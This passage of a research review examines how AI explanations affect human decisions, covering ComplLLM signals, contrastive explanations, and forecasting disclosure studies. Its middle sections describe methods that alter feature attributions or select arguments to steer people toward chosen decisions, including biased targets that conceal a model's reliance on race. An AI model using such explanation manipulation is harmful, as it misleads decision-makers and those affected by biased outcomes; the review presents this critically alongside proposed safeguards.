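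ComplLLM also named findings that were already inputs to the recommendation. It produced 16 different signals, and the ten listed in the paper include three of these inputs: an enlarged heart, pneumonia and partial lung collapse. These three could help only as clues to the two hidden findings.

### Diagnosis, moderation and paper review

The researchers then used real outcomes. For diagnosis, the recommendation was a vision model's estimate of the risk of cardiac dysfunction from an X-ray, the text was the radiologist's report, and blood tests showed the true outcome. For moderation, the texts were conversations between people and a chatbot. A toxicity rating by a member of the largest group of annotators, college-educated millennial Asian women, served as the recommendation, and the majority vote of all annotators was the truth. For paper review, the recommendation was a judgement by Gemini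 2.0 Flash (an older Google model) of whether a conference would accept a paper, the text was the human reviews, and the truth was the conference's decision.

The table shows the accuracy of a statistical model that combines the recommendation with each method's significant findings.

| Information used | Diagnosis | Moderation | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 81.9% | 84.7% | 62.7% |
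| With ComplLLM | 83.9% | 87.8% | 69.2% |
| With HypotheSAEs | 83.1% | 85.4% | 64.9% |
| With BERTopic | 81.8% | 85.6% | 62.7% |
| With a prompt, no examples | 82.5% | 84.7% | 62.7% |
| With a prompt, three examples | 82.3% | 84.7% | 62.7% |

ComplLLM did best on all three tasks, and only its lists clearly improved on the recommendation in every one. For diagnosis and moderation, it came close to a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to predict the outcome directly, without producing any readable findings. Putting the information in a list therefore lost little of its predictive value.

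The gain in diagnosis is small, at two more correct answers per hundred patients, and HypotheSAEs achieved more than half of it without seeing the recommendation. Some of ComplLLM's 12 significant findings add very little. The last three each improve accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, or one patient in 5,000, and the test set had about 4,000 patients.

The researchers conclude that a method must be designed to find complementary information to improve on a recommendation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that design, because ComplLLM also differs from HypotheSAEs in its language model and training. A better test would train ComplLLM the same way but hide the recommendation from it.

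The moderation result may be too high for the same reason as the COMPAS result. The dataset has nearly 8,000 ratings from the chosen group but only about 1,300 conversations, so each conversation appears about six times. If the researchers split the ratings at random, most test conversations also appeared in training. This overlap would favour ComplLLM over untrained prompts.

In paper review, the most valuable signal was "clarity", which added 3.1 percentage points. The word does not show whether the reviewers found the paper clear or confusing. Reviewers comment on clarity very often, so part of the signal's value may come from when ComplLLM mentions it. A statistical model can learn that pattern from past cases, but a person who sees the word once cannot.

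### Tests with decision-makers

The accuracies above show what an ideal user could gain from the lists, and real people may gain less.

The main evidence on real people is a preregistered study of content moderation. Participants read conversations in blocks of seven, judged whether the final response was toxic, and rated their confidence from one to five. In one conversation, a speaker dismisses concern about neo-Nazis in Europe and says people can recognise them by their looks and behaviour. The study displayed conversations in four ways: alone, with signals from HypotheSAEs, with signals from ComplLLM, and with a direct prediction from the model trained to give the answer. The researchers report that ComplLLM's signals improved people's decisions.

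The design was within-subject, so the researchers could compare each participant's answers under different displays. This removes differences in skill between groups, which were a problem in the house-price experiment. The HypotheSAEs display also helps separate the effect of well-chosen signals from the effect of seeing any list at all. For a company, the more important comparison is with the direct prediction. If people do equally well when the screen just shows the answer, the list needs some other justification, such as letting moderators explain their decisions.

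It is less clear that the signals were complementary for these participants. ComplLLM was trained on what one group of annotators tended to miss relative to the majority, and a participant from another background might miss different things. Toxicity also has no independent test. If the study scored answers against the majority vote, as the training did, "better" decisions were those that matched the majority more often. A platform may want that, but it would be a strange way to judge whether a minority has noticed something that others overlooked.

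In a separate study, the decision-maker was a language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted conference decisions with 62.7% accuracy from the papers alone and 76.8% when it also had the human reviews. Adding ComplLLM's signals raised this to 79.7%, with a 95% interval from 78.9% to 80.5%. (One passage in the paper gives the middle figure as 78.8%, which lies outside its own interval and is probably a misprint.)

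Gemini already had the reviews from which ComplLLM drew its signals, so the improvement of 2.9 points did not come from new text. The signals may have pointed Gemini to the important passages. But ComplLLM had trained on about 3,000 papers with known decisions, so its choice of signals could have hinted at the likely decision. Replacing the signals with a bare prediction from a model with the same training would show which explanation is right. The result does not show how a human editor would respond to the signals.

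The radiology lists went to two practising physicians, a cardiologist and an internist, who are both professors of medicine. The cardiologist discussed three patients and the internist four, six different patients in all. For each patient, they first saw the report, the image and the vision model's prediction, and said whether they agreed with the prediction. They then saw ComplLLM's findings, followed by a revised prediction that took the findings into account.

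Both physicians thought that the findings mostly fitted their medical knowledge. One exception was "negative pleural effusion", which ComplLLM listed for a patient they had both discussed. The entry stood for a statement that the patient had neither an effusion nor a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The physicians considered it only half relevant, because the absence of a pneumothorax reveals little about heart disease or the most likely alternative diagnosis. Yet "negative pneumothorax" was the most valuable signal in the diagnosis task, adding 0.48 percentage points. Radiologists may rule out a pneumothorax more often for some kinds of patient than for others, in which case the phrase would indicate the kind of patient rather than the state of the heart.

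The cardiologist also noticed that ComplLLM had missed one patient's history of heart problems, possibly because it was prompted only for radiological findings. In another case, the internist accepted the findings but thought they might agree with the prediction without adding anything to it. Physicians cannot see whether the vision model has already used a finding, though they can judge whether it is relevant.

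Both saw a practical use for the lists. Clinicians already write down evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the cardiologist thought the lists could help emergency doctors and general internists with less training in cardiology. The interviews are useful for finding faults, but they did not measure whether the physicians' diagnoses improved.

### Readable findings and their risks

An ILIV-SHAP table can score only a model's inputs, and someone must interpret the numbers. ComplLLM can take a page of ordinary prose as input, and its output is in words that doctors and moderators already use. A doctor can also check an entry against the report in seconds. This partly provides the verifiability that Fok and Weld ask for, although the doctor can verify only that the finding is in the report, not that the recommendation missed it.

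The words can also mislead, because a list of names does not show whether each finding should raise or lower the estimate. In the formula used to generate the artificial diagnoses, a report that rules out edema has 2.2 times the odds of heart disease of an otherwise identical report that does not mention it. The formula's weights came from real patients, whose radiologists may have been more likely to comment on edema when they already suspected a heart problem. ComplLLM named "no pulmonary edema" as a signal in that test. Most doctors would probably find the phrase reassuring and lower their estimate, even though the data supported raising it. Showing the revised prediction next to the list, as the researchers did for the two physicians, would reveal the mistake.

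Labelling errors are harder to detect. Qwen3-8B proposes the findings, decides which texts contain them and then serves as the model under training. The check against invented findings relies on those same labels, so if Qwen3-8B misreads a phrase, the reward may reinforce the error. The researchers repeated the first two steps twice, and the lists of findings overlapped by an average of 98% for radiology, 89% for moderation and 90% for paper review. This shows that the procedure is stable, but a model can make the same mistake every time. The researchers suggest pooling candidate findings from several language models, which might expose some of these errors.

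Estimates for rare findings are unreliable, so the researchers dropped findings that appeared in fewer than 20 cases for radiology and paper review, or fewer than 10 for moderation. Even with 20 cases, the estimates are imprecise. If half of 20 patients with a finding have the disease, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. A higher threshold would make the estimates more reliable but discard more findings.

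The researchers added the discarded findings back to see what they had lost, and the improvement was close to zero in all three tasks. In radiology, it was an estimated 0.1 percentage points (interval −0.4 to 0.6). But an average over all patients is a poor test of a rare finding, because one that appeared in one patient in a thousand and corrected a wrong diagnosis every time would add only 0.1 points.

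The written reasons need the most caution because, for supervised fine-tuning, a language model writes an argument for each target list after receiving the list. Its prompt requires it to quote the report and explain why each finding matters for the heart and what that finding adds to the prediction. If the report contains other cardiac findings, the model must state that the prediction is assumed to reflect them already, and it must not argue that they belonged on the list.

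That assumption may be false. The fourth step selects findings with the outcome known, so it can leave out a finding because that finding pointed away from what happened to the patient, even if the vision model never detected it. The written reason for the omission would then be false. The reasons are also not based on examining the vision model, so they cannot establish what it used.

ComplLLM's final prompt calls for only the names of findings, and there is a good case for showing users nothing more. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* covers a 2026 study of chest imaging in which better written rationales made readers less likely to reject a language model's correct suggestions but more likely to accept its incorrect ones. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a similar result among people screening entries to a social-impact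 competition. Recommendations alone improved their decisions, but adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more often without improving the outcome. Those explanations supported a recommendation, whereas ComplLLM's findings often count against one, but a fluent reason for departing from good advice could be just as persuasive.

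## Explanations built on a prediction of the person's own choice

ILIV-SHAP uses records of human judgement to estimate what information is worth. A model trained on such records can predict what a person will choose. Software can then explain how its recommendation differs from the predicted choice, or search for the explanation most likely to change the person's mind.

A doctor who was about to prescribe one drug and sees the software recommend another probably wants to know why the second is better than the first. A *contrastive explanation* answers that question by comparing the recommended option with an alternative, which philosophers call the *foil*. Most software explains only why the recommended option is good. When it does compare options, the foil is often the model's second choice, which may not be what the person had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human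 Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues instead chose the foil by predicting what people would pick.

### Pilates or resistance training

Participants in the experiment chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The software recommends Pilates but predicts that many people would choose resistance training.

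Both choices come from one scoring formula with two sets of weights. The formula adds up weighted measures of how well an exercise matches a character's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers learned one set of weights from a kinesiology expert's 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises, and the other from 100 choices by 20 people recruited online. With the second set, the formula correctly predicted which of two exercises people would prefer in 69% of cases.

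The software produces an explanation in four steps:

1. Find the exercise that scores highest with the expert's weights.
2. Find the exercise that scores highest with the ordinary people's weights, leaving out the recommended one.
3. Compare the two on each dimension, using the expert's weights.
4. Have GPT-4 turn the differences into sentences and add facts the reader may need, such as that running is good for losing weight.

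The third step is a subtraction:

$$\Delta=w_e\circ g(x,y_{\text{rec}})-w_e\circ g(x,y_{\text{foil}})$$

Here *x* is the character, *g* lists how well an exercise matches the character on each dimension, *w*ₑ holds the expert's weights, and the circle means multiplying dimension by dimension. A positive number marks an advantage of the recommended exercise, and a negative number an advantage of the foil.

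The explanation for Natalie states that resistance training may build more muscle but that Pilates does more for flexibility. The ordinary explanation also mentions that Pilates is gentle, done indoors and usually in a group, although resistance training is no worse on those points.

Because of the second step, "many people's choice" describes the foil only loosely. In a test with 50 new characters, both sets of weights ranked the same exercise first 60% of the time. In such cases the software shows the runner-up, so the foil is people's most likely mistake, which may not be their most likely choice.

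The third step also does not use the ordinary people's weights, so the explanation shows how the two exercises differ, which may not be where the person went wrong. Suppose that for another character, Pilates is one point worse than resistance training for muscle, one point better for flexibility and one point better for company.

| Dimension | Expert's weight | Person's weight | Advantage of Pilates, expert's weights | Advantage of Pilates, person's weights | Disagreement |
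|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The expert would choose Pilates and the person would choose resistance training. The software would present flexibility and company as the advantages of Pilates. But the person already gives company the right weight, and a third of the disagreement comes from the person giving muscle too much weight. The last column shows what the person needs to reconsider. Buçinca and colleagues could have calculated those values because they had both sets of weights.

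### Accuracy with advice and skill without it

The researchers recruited 800 people online and analysed the answers of 628. Each participant chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with one of five displays, then for another five without help. The advice came from a simulated model that was right for ten of the 14 characters.

The table gives average accuracy on the last five characters, adjusted for how well people did on the first five. It also shows how often people accepted the advice when it was wrong.

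| Display | Later accuracy without help | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 32% | – |
| Advice with ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice later scored eight percentage points higher on a five-question test than those who had seen ordinary explanations (*p* = 0.02 after correction), a difference of less than half a question. Their advantage over people who had seen contrasts with a random exercise was weaker (*p* = 0.09). The evidence is therefore better for the display as a whole than for its new part, the prediction of people's choices. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from the list was usually a reasonable option, which would narrow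 the difference between the two kinds of contrast.

Using the person's actual first choice did not improve learning further. The software no longer had to predict what the person was thinking, but people who already agreed with the advice got an ordinary explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts. People who chose first also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the contrast before deciding. This is a practical problem for any method that asks people for their own judgement first.

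While the advice was on the screen, people were right 56% of the time with the predicted contrast and 58% with the ordinary explanation. The difference was not significant, though the data do not rule out a modest loss of accuracy. With either explanation, people did much better than without advice (31%) but worse than the model (71%), so neither explanation produced complementary performance.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy to 14%, compared with 29% for unassisted people on the same questions. The contrast could not help much in these cases because the foil was wrong too. The researchers also used common human mistakes as the wrong recommendations, which probably made them easier to accept.

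Predicted contrasts helped some people more than others. After seeing them, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking reached 52% on the final test, while those who scored low reached 42%. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so a company could not rely on users' ratings of their own competence to tell how much they had learned.

The final test came straight after the advice, so it is unknown whether the skill lasted. Other research suggests that this may depend on how much of the work people do themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in three stages. In the middle stage, most of them could give up a fraction of a point to see part of the solution. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking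 for help. Once the analysis accounted for this, how often they asked made no clear difference. The result is a correlation, and the help consisted of answers without explanations, but it fits the idea that comparing two options teaches more than reading a justification for one.

### Attributions altered to reach a target

Buçinca's team used a prediction of people's choices to decide which comparison to explain. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used one to rewrite the explanation. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the features of the case, the model's recommendation and the feature attribution on the screen. They then searched for an attribution that would lead people to a chosen decision:

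$$\min_{e'}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(H(x,y^m,e'),\hat y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i e'_i\Bigr)=\operatorname{sign}(y^m)$$

Here *H* is the network that predicts the person's decision, *x* the case, *y*ᵐ the recommendation, *e′* the new attribution and *ŷ* the target decision. The loss 𝓛 is small when the network gives the target decision a high probability. The constraint requires the scores to sum to a positive number if the recommendation is positive and a negative number if it is negative.

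The search starts from random scores and does not use the model that made the recommendation. Suppose that model predicts a high income and SHAP gives +0.3 to education, +0.2 to working hours and −0.1 to age. An altered table with −0.2 for education, 0 for working hours and +0.3 for age would also satisfy the constraint because its total is positive, even though it reverses the signs for education and age.

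Even this constraint may have been weak in practice. The printed penalty for breaking it is either 0 or 1, so a small change to the scores usually doesn't change the penalty. A search that works by small changes would get no guidance from it, unless the software used a smoother version.

Li and Yin trained the network on the decisions of 272 people, then tested the altered attributions in an experiment with 1,189 participants. Each participant judged 15 cases in one of four tasks and saw an altered attribution or an explanation from SHAP or LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases.

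In one version, the researchers acted as an attacker and set the target as a high income for every man and a low one for every woman, or as reoffending for every Black defendant and no reoffending for every white defendant. In the other, the target was meant to help. The researchers set it by predicting what the person would decide alone and statistically combining that prediction with the model's recommendation. The combined answer was generally more accurate than either.

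| Task | Recommendations correct | Human decisions predicted correctly | Harmful targets | Helpful targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 74% | less fair (*p* < 0.05) | more accurate |
| Reoffending | 62% | 79% | less fair (*p* < 0.05) | more accurate |
| Biased text | 79% | 65% | less fair (*p* < 0.01) | more accurate |
| Toxic text | 86% | 76% | less fair (*p* < 0.1) | no significant change |

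Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives and the gap in false negatives. In each task, they report a clear or marginal effect on only one gap. Their conclusion that people are "easily influenced" is therefore somewhat strong, but a system used for thousands of decisions could still do harm with a small effect on each.

Participants rated the altered attributions as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the genuine ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. Their result is a little narrower than that, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and was asked to rate it, not to look for signs of tampering. People who could compare the altered tables with the originals might have noticed the changes.

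### Choosing which arguments to show

The same laboratory's next method controlled which parts of each explanation people saw, without changing the text. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each feature might have affected a model's prediction of someone's income or reoffending. For example, it might argue that a felony charge makes reoffending more likely. GPT-4 had no access to the model's workings, so these were plausible arguments, not descriptions of how the model reached its prediction.

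Simply showing people the analyses did not help. In a first experiment with 284 people, accuracy did not differ significantly between those who saw only the recommendation, those who also saw all the analyses together, and those who saw the analyses one at a time in random order.

The researchers then used data from the random-order group to model how each analysis changes people's minds. Their model represents a person's leaning as a hidden state. The case and the recommendation set its starting value, and it changes after each analysis, depending on whether the person agrees with that analysis. The final state gives the probability of each decision. The value of showing analysis *r* next is

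$$U(r)=\log\frac{P(\text{target decision after }r)}{P(\text{target decision before }r)}$$

The algorithm also counts the expected gains from later analyses. Suppose a person has a 40% chance of making the target decision. An analysis of occupation would raise it to 50%, and one of age would then raise it to 60%. The values of these two increases are log 1.25 and log 1.2, which add up to log 1.5, the value of going from 40% to 60%. If every remaining analysis would lower the chance, the algorithm stops. The target decision is again the statistical combination of the recommendation and the person's predicted unaided decision.

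A second experiment had 447 participants for income and 397 for reoffending. For income, people who saw the selected analyses were more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation (*p* < 0.001), analyses in random order (*p* = 0.007) or analyses ordered by LIME's importance scores (*p* = 0.041). For reoffending, they did better than people who saw analyses in random order (*p* = 0.006), by importance (*p* = 0.047) or all at once (*p* < 0.001), but Li and colleagues list no significant gain over the recommendation alone. The two comparisons with importance order would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. But in a smaller follow-up that held the number of analyses equal, people who saw the selected analyses again did better than people who saw analyses by importance, for both income (*p* = 0.032) and reoffending (*p* = 0.012).

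The algorithm mainly helped people reject bad advice. They accepted wrong recommendations less often in both tasks, but did not reject correct ones significantly more or less often than with the other kinds of advice. They also read fewer analyses, averaging 3.0 per income case compared with 4.9 in random order.

The selection was one-sided. For income predictions, 64% of the analyses shown supported the recommendation when the algorithm was selecting for acceptance, and 11% did when it was selecting for rejection. For reoffending predictions, the figures were 69% and 15%. When the algorithm was selecting for acceptance of a high-income prediction, one of the three analyses it chose most often was that the person was male. The objective rewards analyses that produce the intended response, whether or not anyone would want a decision to depend on them.

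### Rewarding explanations for correct decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations for people judging whether short social media posts came from a person or an AI. Each explanation listed things to look for and gave no recommendation. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and used them to train a simulator that predicts how people will answer after reading a post and its explanation.

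They then trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write explanations that earn a high reward from the simulator. Leaving aside penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model, the reward is

$$r=\log S(y\mid x,e)$$

where *S* is the simulated probability that a person who reads post *x* and explanation *e* gives the correct answer *y*. The target in training is therefore the truth, which is an improvement on the estimated targets in *From Text to Trust*. When the trained model explains a new post, it has to work without the answer.

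In an experiment with 1,277 people, those who saw these explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the posts. The best alternative, training on decisions simulated by a language model instead of real human decisions, gave 55.2%. Training on which explanations people preferred did no better. In a second task, guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 61.7%. These are large gains, and the comparison with simulated decisions is good evidence that data on real human decisions matters.

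It is less clear what people gained from the explanations. One AI-written post contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could point to its neatly balanced emotions, which people associate with AI, or to its informal language, which they associate with a human writer. After training, 81.4% of the explanations for AI-written posts pointed to features associated with AI, compared with under 40% for the alternatives. The explanations may have taught people what to look for, or they may only have conveyed the model's verdict without stating it.

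If the explanations conveyed a verdict, stating the verdict directly might have worked better. Before this training, Qwen 3.6 judged posts correctly 76.4% of the time when it played a participant. Shu and colleagues had no condition in which people saw a model's answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped more than a plain recommendation would have.

### Informing people and steering them

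A prediction of someone's choice can help find what they have overlooked, which is how Buçinca's team used it. But the target is just an input in the objectives of Li and Yin and of Li, Zhu and colleagues. A designer can replace a helpful target with a harmful one without changing anything else, and Li and Yin did so. Shu and colleagues cite that work, but their discussion of limitations covers only the logarithm in the reward. Their method would work the same way with any other label in place of the truth.

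Li and colleagues defend explanations that do not describe the model. They argue that such explanations can still make people think about the case, that several lines of reasoning may lead to the same recommendation, and that standard methods such as LIME are often inaccurate too. They suggest that the model's exact reasoning may not matter if the aim is a correct decision. They accept that it does matter when people need to understand the model, and that plausible arguments could hide the model's biases.

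The defence is reasonable for arguments that the software presents as a second opinion. It is much weaker for an altered attribution, because a table of feature scores looks like a description of the model. A judge might use such a table to check whether a risk score depends on race. The search will give race a low feature score if that makes people more likely to reach the target decision, however heavily the model relies on race.

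Steering can also remove the benefit of having a person decide. Suppose a judge knows that a defendant has just entered a treatment programme, which the records do not show. The judge has a good reason to depart from the target, but the algorithm cannot account for it and will search for arguments that overcome the judge's reluctance. Even if the targets are more accurate on average, steering may worsen people's decisions in the cases where their private information could have helped most.

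Two measurements would help to show whether an explanation informs people or steers them. One is how well people later decide without help, since they should improve if they learned what they were missing, but not if they were merely pushed. Only Buçinca's team measured this. The other is how well people decide when the target is wrong. If they follow wrong targets as readily as right ones, the explanation is not helping them judge.

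Honest contrasts can also steer people to some extent. When participants in the exercise experiment rejected the recommendation, they were more likely to choose the foil if it was on the screen. They did so about equally often whether the foil was a predicted choice or a random exercise, and in both cases the screen presented it as what many people would choose.

### Proposed safeguards

Li and Yin call for protecting the data on how people respond to explanations, because anyone who has it can train a model to influence people. They also want users to learn how to interpret explanations. Li and colleagues also recommend access controls and continuous monitoring for unusual patterns in people's decisions. They suggest making users aware that an analysis may not match the model's reasoning, and consulting several language models to reveal other interpretations. Where the model's real explanations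 are available, they would use the algorithm only to choose which to show.

Buçinca and colleagues are more concerned about teaching people false information. The facts in their explanations were true even when the recommendation was wrong, but a less reliable system could teach mistakes as effectively as facts. They recommend showing explanations only when the model is confident in both its recommendation and its reasoning, and suggest that other AI agents could check the explanations.

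Security measures mainly protect against outsiders. *When AI Persuades* (2026) treats explanations as a way for an attacker to distort human judgement. But the company that runs the system already has the data and sets the target, and it may have its own reasons to influence users.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which examines personalised AI advice on a financial decision, warns that asking people for their initial position also reveals whose position could shift the most. A system could therefore use a first-round judgement to persuade people as well as inform them. A general notice that the advice is personalised may not protect them enough. The paper proposes asking people beforehand what evidence would justify changing their decision, and showing an unpersonalised version of the advice next to the personalised one. For an altered attribution, the original SHAP or LIME table would appear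 beside it so that users could see which scores had changed.

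## Demand forecasting: telling people which information the model does not have

Suppose a shop manager is ordering ice cream and has a sales forecast from a model. The manager knows that a music festival will open across the road on Saturday, but the model has no data on festivals. The manager must decide how far to depart from the forecast because of this private information. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) studies how people make such decisions and how to help them.

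### Averaging with the same weight every time

Their hypothesis is that people use *naïve advice weighting*. They take a weighted average of the advice and their own forecast, with the same weight in every case:

$$\text{final forecast}=w\times\text{advice}+(1-w)\times\text{own forecast}$$

The weight *w* does not depend on whether the person knows something useful that the model does not.

In an invented example, the model forecasts sales of 100 ice creams and 100 packs of batteries, which would be right for an ordinary weekend. A festival will add 40 ice cream sales, which the manager predicts correctly. But the manager is worse than the model at estimating ordinary demand from past sales, and overestimates it by 20 for each product.

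| Product | Advice | Manager's own forecast | Average of the two | Advice plus private information | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 100 | 160 | 130 | 140 | 140 |
| Batteries | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 |

With equal weights, the manager stays too close to the advice for ice cream, where the manager's private information matters, and moves too far from it for batteries, where the manager has no private information. No single weight corrects both forecasts. Giving the advice a weight of one third would make the ice cream forecast right but raise the battery forecast to 113. A general warning to trust the model less would also improve the ice cream forecast and worsen the battery forecast, and general encouragement to trust it more would do the reverse.

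### Three experiments on departing from advice

In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the model's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the expected bias towards constant weights and estimated that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Removing the bias completely would therefore reduce error by about 17% to 38%.

The second experiment tested *feature transparency*, which means telling people which features the model uses but not how it uses them. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the advice, and their error fell by 25%.

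In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging altogether by encouraging them to start from the advice and adjust it only for their private information, as in the fifth column of the table. Error fell by 34%. If both reductions are relative to advice without any disclosure, the third approach removed about 12% of the error that remained with feature transparency. This comparison is rough because it spans two experiments.

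The third approach resembles an earlier proposal for collecting forecasts. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) suggest asking people how much to adjust the model's forecast for information that only they have. They call the answer a *private information adjustment*, and prove in simplified models that it is more useful than the person's complete forecast because human judgement contains random error. In the example, the manager would answer 40 for ice cream and 0 for batteries, so the mistaken 20 would not enter the calculation.

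The approach depends on people estimating the effect of their private information well. If the manager expected the festival to add 60 ice creams, their own forecast would be 180. Averaging it with the advice would give exactly 140, while adding the 60 to the advice would give 160. People who stop averaging lose a crude protection against exaggerated hunches.

Feature transparency is also simpler than the methods in earlier sections, because the same list of features applies to every product. Guo and colleagues could have tested something similar in their house-price experiment by showing a fixed sentence about the disguised features.

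### Reminders beside every house

A fixed disclosure does not always improve decisions. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 664 people were asked to predict house prices using a model's estimate and eight facts about each house. The model lacked three of those facts: the rating of material and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. It was about 70% accurate by the researchers' measure, compared with 81% for a model with all eight.

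Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then predicted prices for another 12 without feedback. The researchers did not tell one group which facts the model lacked. They told a second group once, before practice. A third group was also shown the three missing facts highlighted beside every house, with a note suggesting that participants consider them. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing facts raised the price of half and lowered the price of the rest. Participants therefore could not succeed by always guessing above the model.

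The repeated reminders made people's predictions follow a combination of the model's estimate and the missing facts much more closely, mainly because experienced house hunters now used both. But accuracy did not improve significantly.

| Disclosure | How much closer people came to the true price than the model did |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, before practice | $15,560 |
| Once, then beside every house | $20,226 |

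Less experienced people did slightly worse after the single disclosure than with none. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the disclosure made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct it. The evidence for harm is weak, because the estimate is only about twice its standard error and the analysis treated each person's 12 predictions as independent. However, one experienced participant gave the missing information as a reason for ignoring the model altogether.

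Participants may have had little left to learn from the disclosure. In their written comments, 80% mentioned using at least one of the missing facts, and the group without the disclosure had also learned to use them. Participants had only eight facts to look through and had seen the true price of 12 houses. Disclosure may help more where people have hundreds of facts and wait months for feedback. Workers who screen calls about child maltreatment are in that position, and in earlier interviews they said they were unsure which information their model had.

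### A photograph the model did not see

In another experiment, all participants knew what information the model lacked, but only some had that information themselves. For *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict house prices from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants saw the same facts as the model, and others also saw a photograph of the house. Everyone estimated the price, saw the model's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then gave a final price. The analysis covers 101 people and 15 houses.

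| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the model's advice | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with the photograph achieved complementary performance, beating the model by $15,071 on average. Those without it beat the model by $2,985, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Private information helped even people who were much worse than the model on their own, which is encouraging for disclosure. We cannot tell from the experiment how much the disclosure contributed, because everyone received it.

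Hemmer and colleagues also calculate how much lower the average error would have been than the model's if the more accurate estimate, the person's or the model's, had been used for each house. In the photograph group, the reduction would have been $61,970, and participants achieved 45% of it. In the other group, it would have been $42,995, and participants achieved 34%.

Picking the better estimate every time requires knowing the true price, so these percentages do not mean that people wasted more than half of their information. Even two people with identical facts make different errors, so there would always be something to gain by choosing between their estimates in hindsight. The group without the photograph had no facts that the model lacked, yet its potential was more than two thirds of the other group's.

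### What a per-case explanation would add

Feature disclosure shows people that the model lacks a fact, but not how much that fact should change a particular estimate. One of Holstein's participants assumed that the model took "an average stance" on the missing facts, then adjusted the estimate up or down from there. This is nearly the right method, but choosing the average is difficult.

One of the houses in the experiment was built in 2004, has a finish rating of 8 out of 10, and received an estimate of $197,859. Suppose, using invented figures, that each rating point is worth $15,000, the average house scores 6, and similar houses of the same age score 7. The model learned from the prices of other recent houses, which already reflected their better finish, so its estimate already includes the $15,000 difference between a 6 and a 7. A participant should therefore add only $15,000 for the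 difference between a 7 and an 8, rather than the $30,000 they would get by comparing the house with the overall average.

If the missing fact changes the price by a fixed amount per point, and a well-fitted model knows the other facts *x*, the right adjustment is

$$c\,\bigl(z-\mathbb{E}[Z\mid x]\bigr)$$

where *z* is the actual rating, *c* is the value of one point and the last term is the average rating of houses with the same known facts. A per-case explanation could supply that last term by stating, for example, that the estimate already reflects a finish of about 7. The participant would then know what to compare the 8 with.

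Calculating it requires records of the missing fact. As Holstein and colleagues point out, a model often lacks a fact because no dataset contains it, so nobody can check how much of it the model captures indirectly. If good records exist, the simplest solution is to add the fact to the model. This kind of explanation is therefore useful in fairly few cases, such as when a company has finish ratings for a few hundred houses but not for the thousands in its training data.

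People's first-round judgements could also help show where the model lacks information, because private information affects those judgements even if nobody writes it down. Software could use past forecasts, advice and sales to estimate for which products managers' forecasts add information to the model's. This estimate is ACIV with the roles of person and model reversed. The screen could then show, for example, that managers' forecasts had added a lot for ice cream in summer and almost nothing for batteries. None of these experiments tested such a display.

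*On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022), an early report on the photograph experiment, suggests using feature importance to check whether information that seems unique to the person is already reflected in the model's advice. This would work for direct overlap. If the photograph makes a house look large, a high importance score for floor area would warn the participant that the model has already taken size into account. It would work less well for indirect overlap, because the score for year of construction would not show how much the model uses the year as a proxy for the quality of the finish.

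### Counting the same evidence twice

The participant who adds $30,000 for the finish counts part of it twice. Amin and colleagues study this mistake in a mathematical theory of advice. In their theory, the truth is a number such as next week's demand, and the world contains many small cues about it, each equally reliable and with independent errors. The person forms an estimate from some of the cues and the AI from others. The *information overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

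$$\lambda=\frac{\text{number of cues both have}}{\text{number of cues the AI has}}$$

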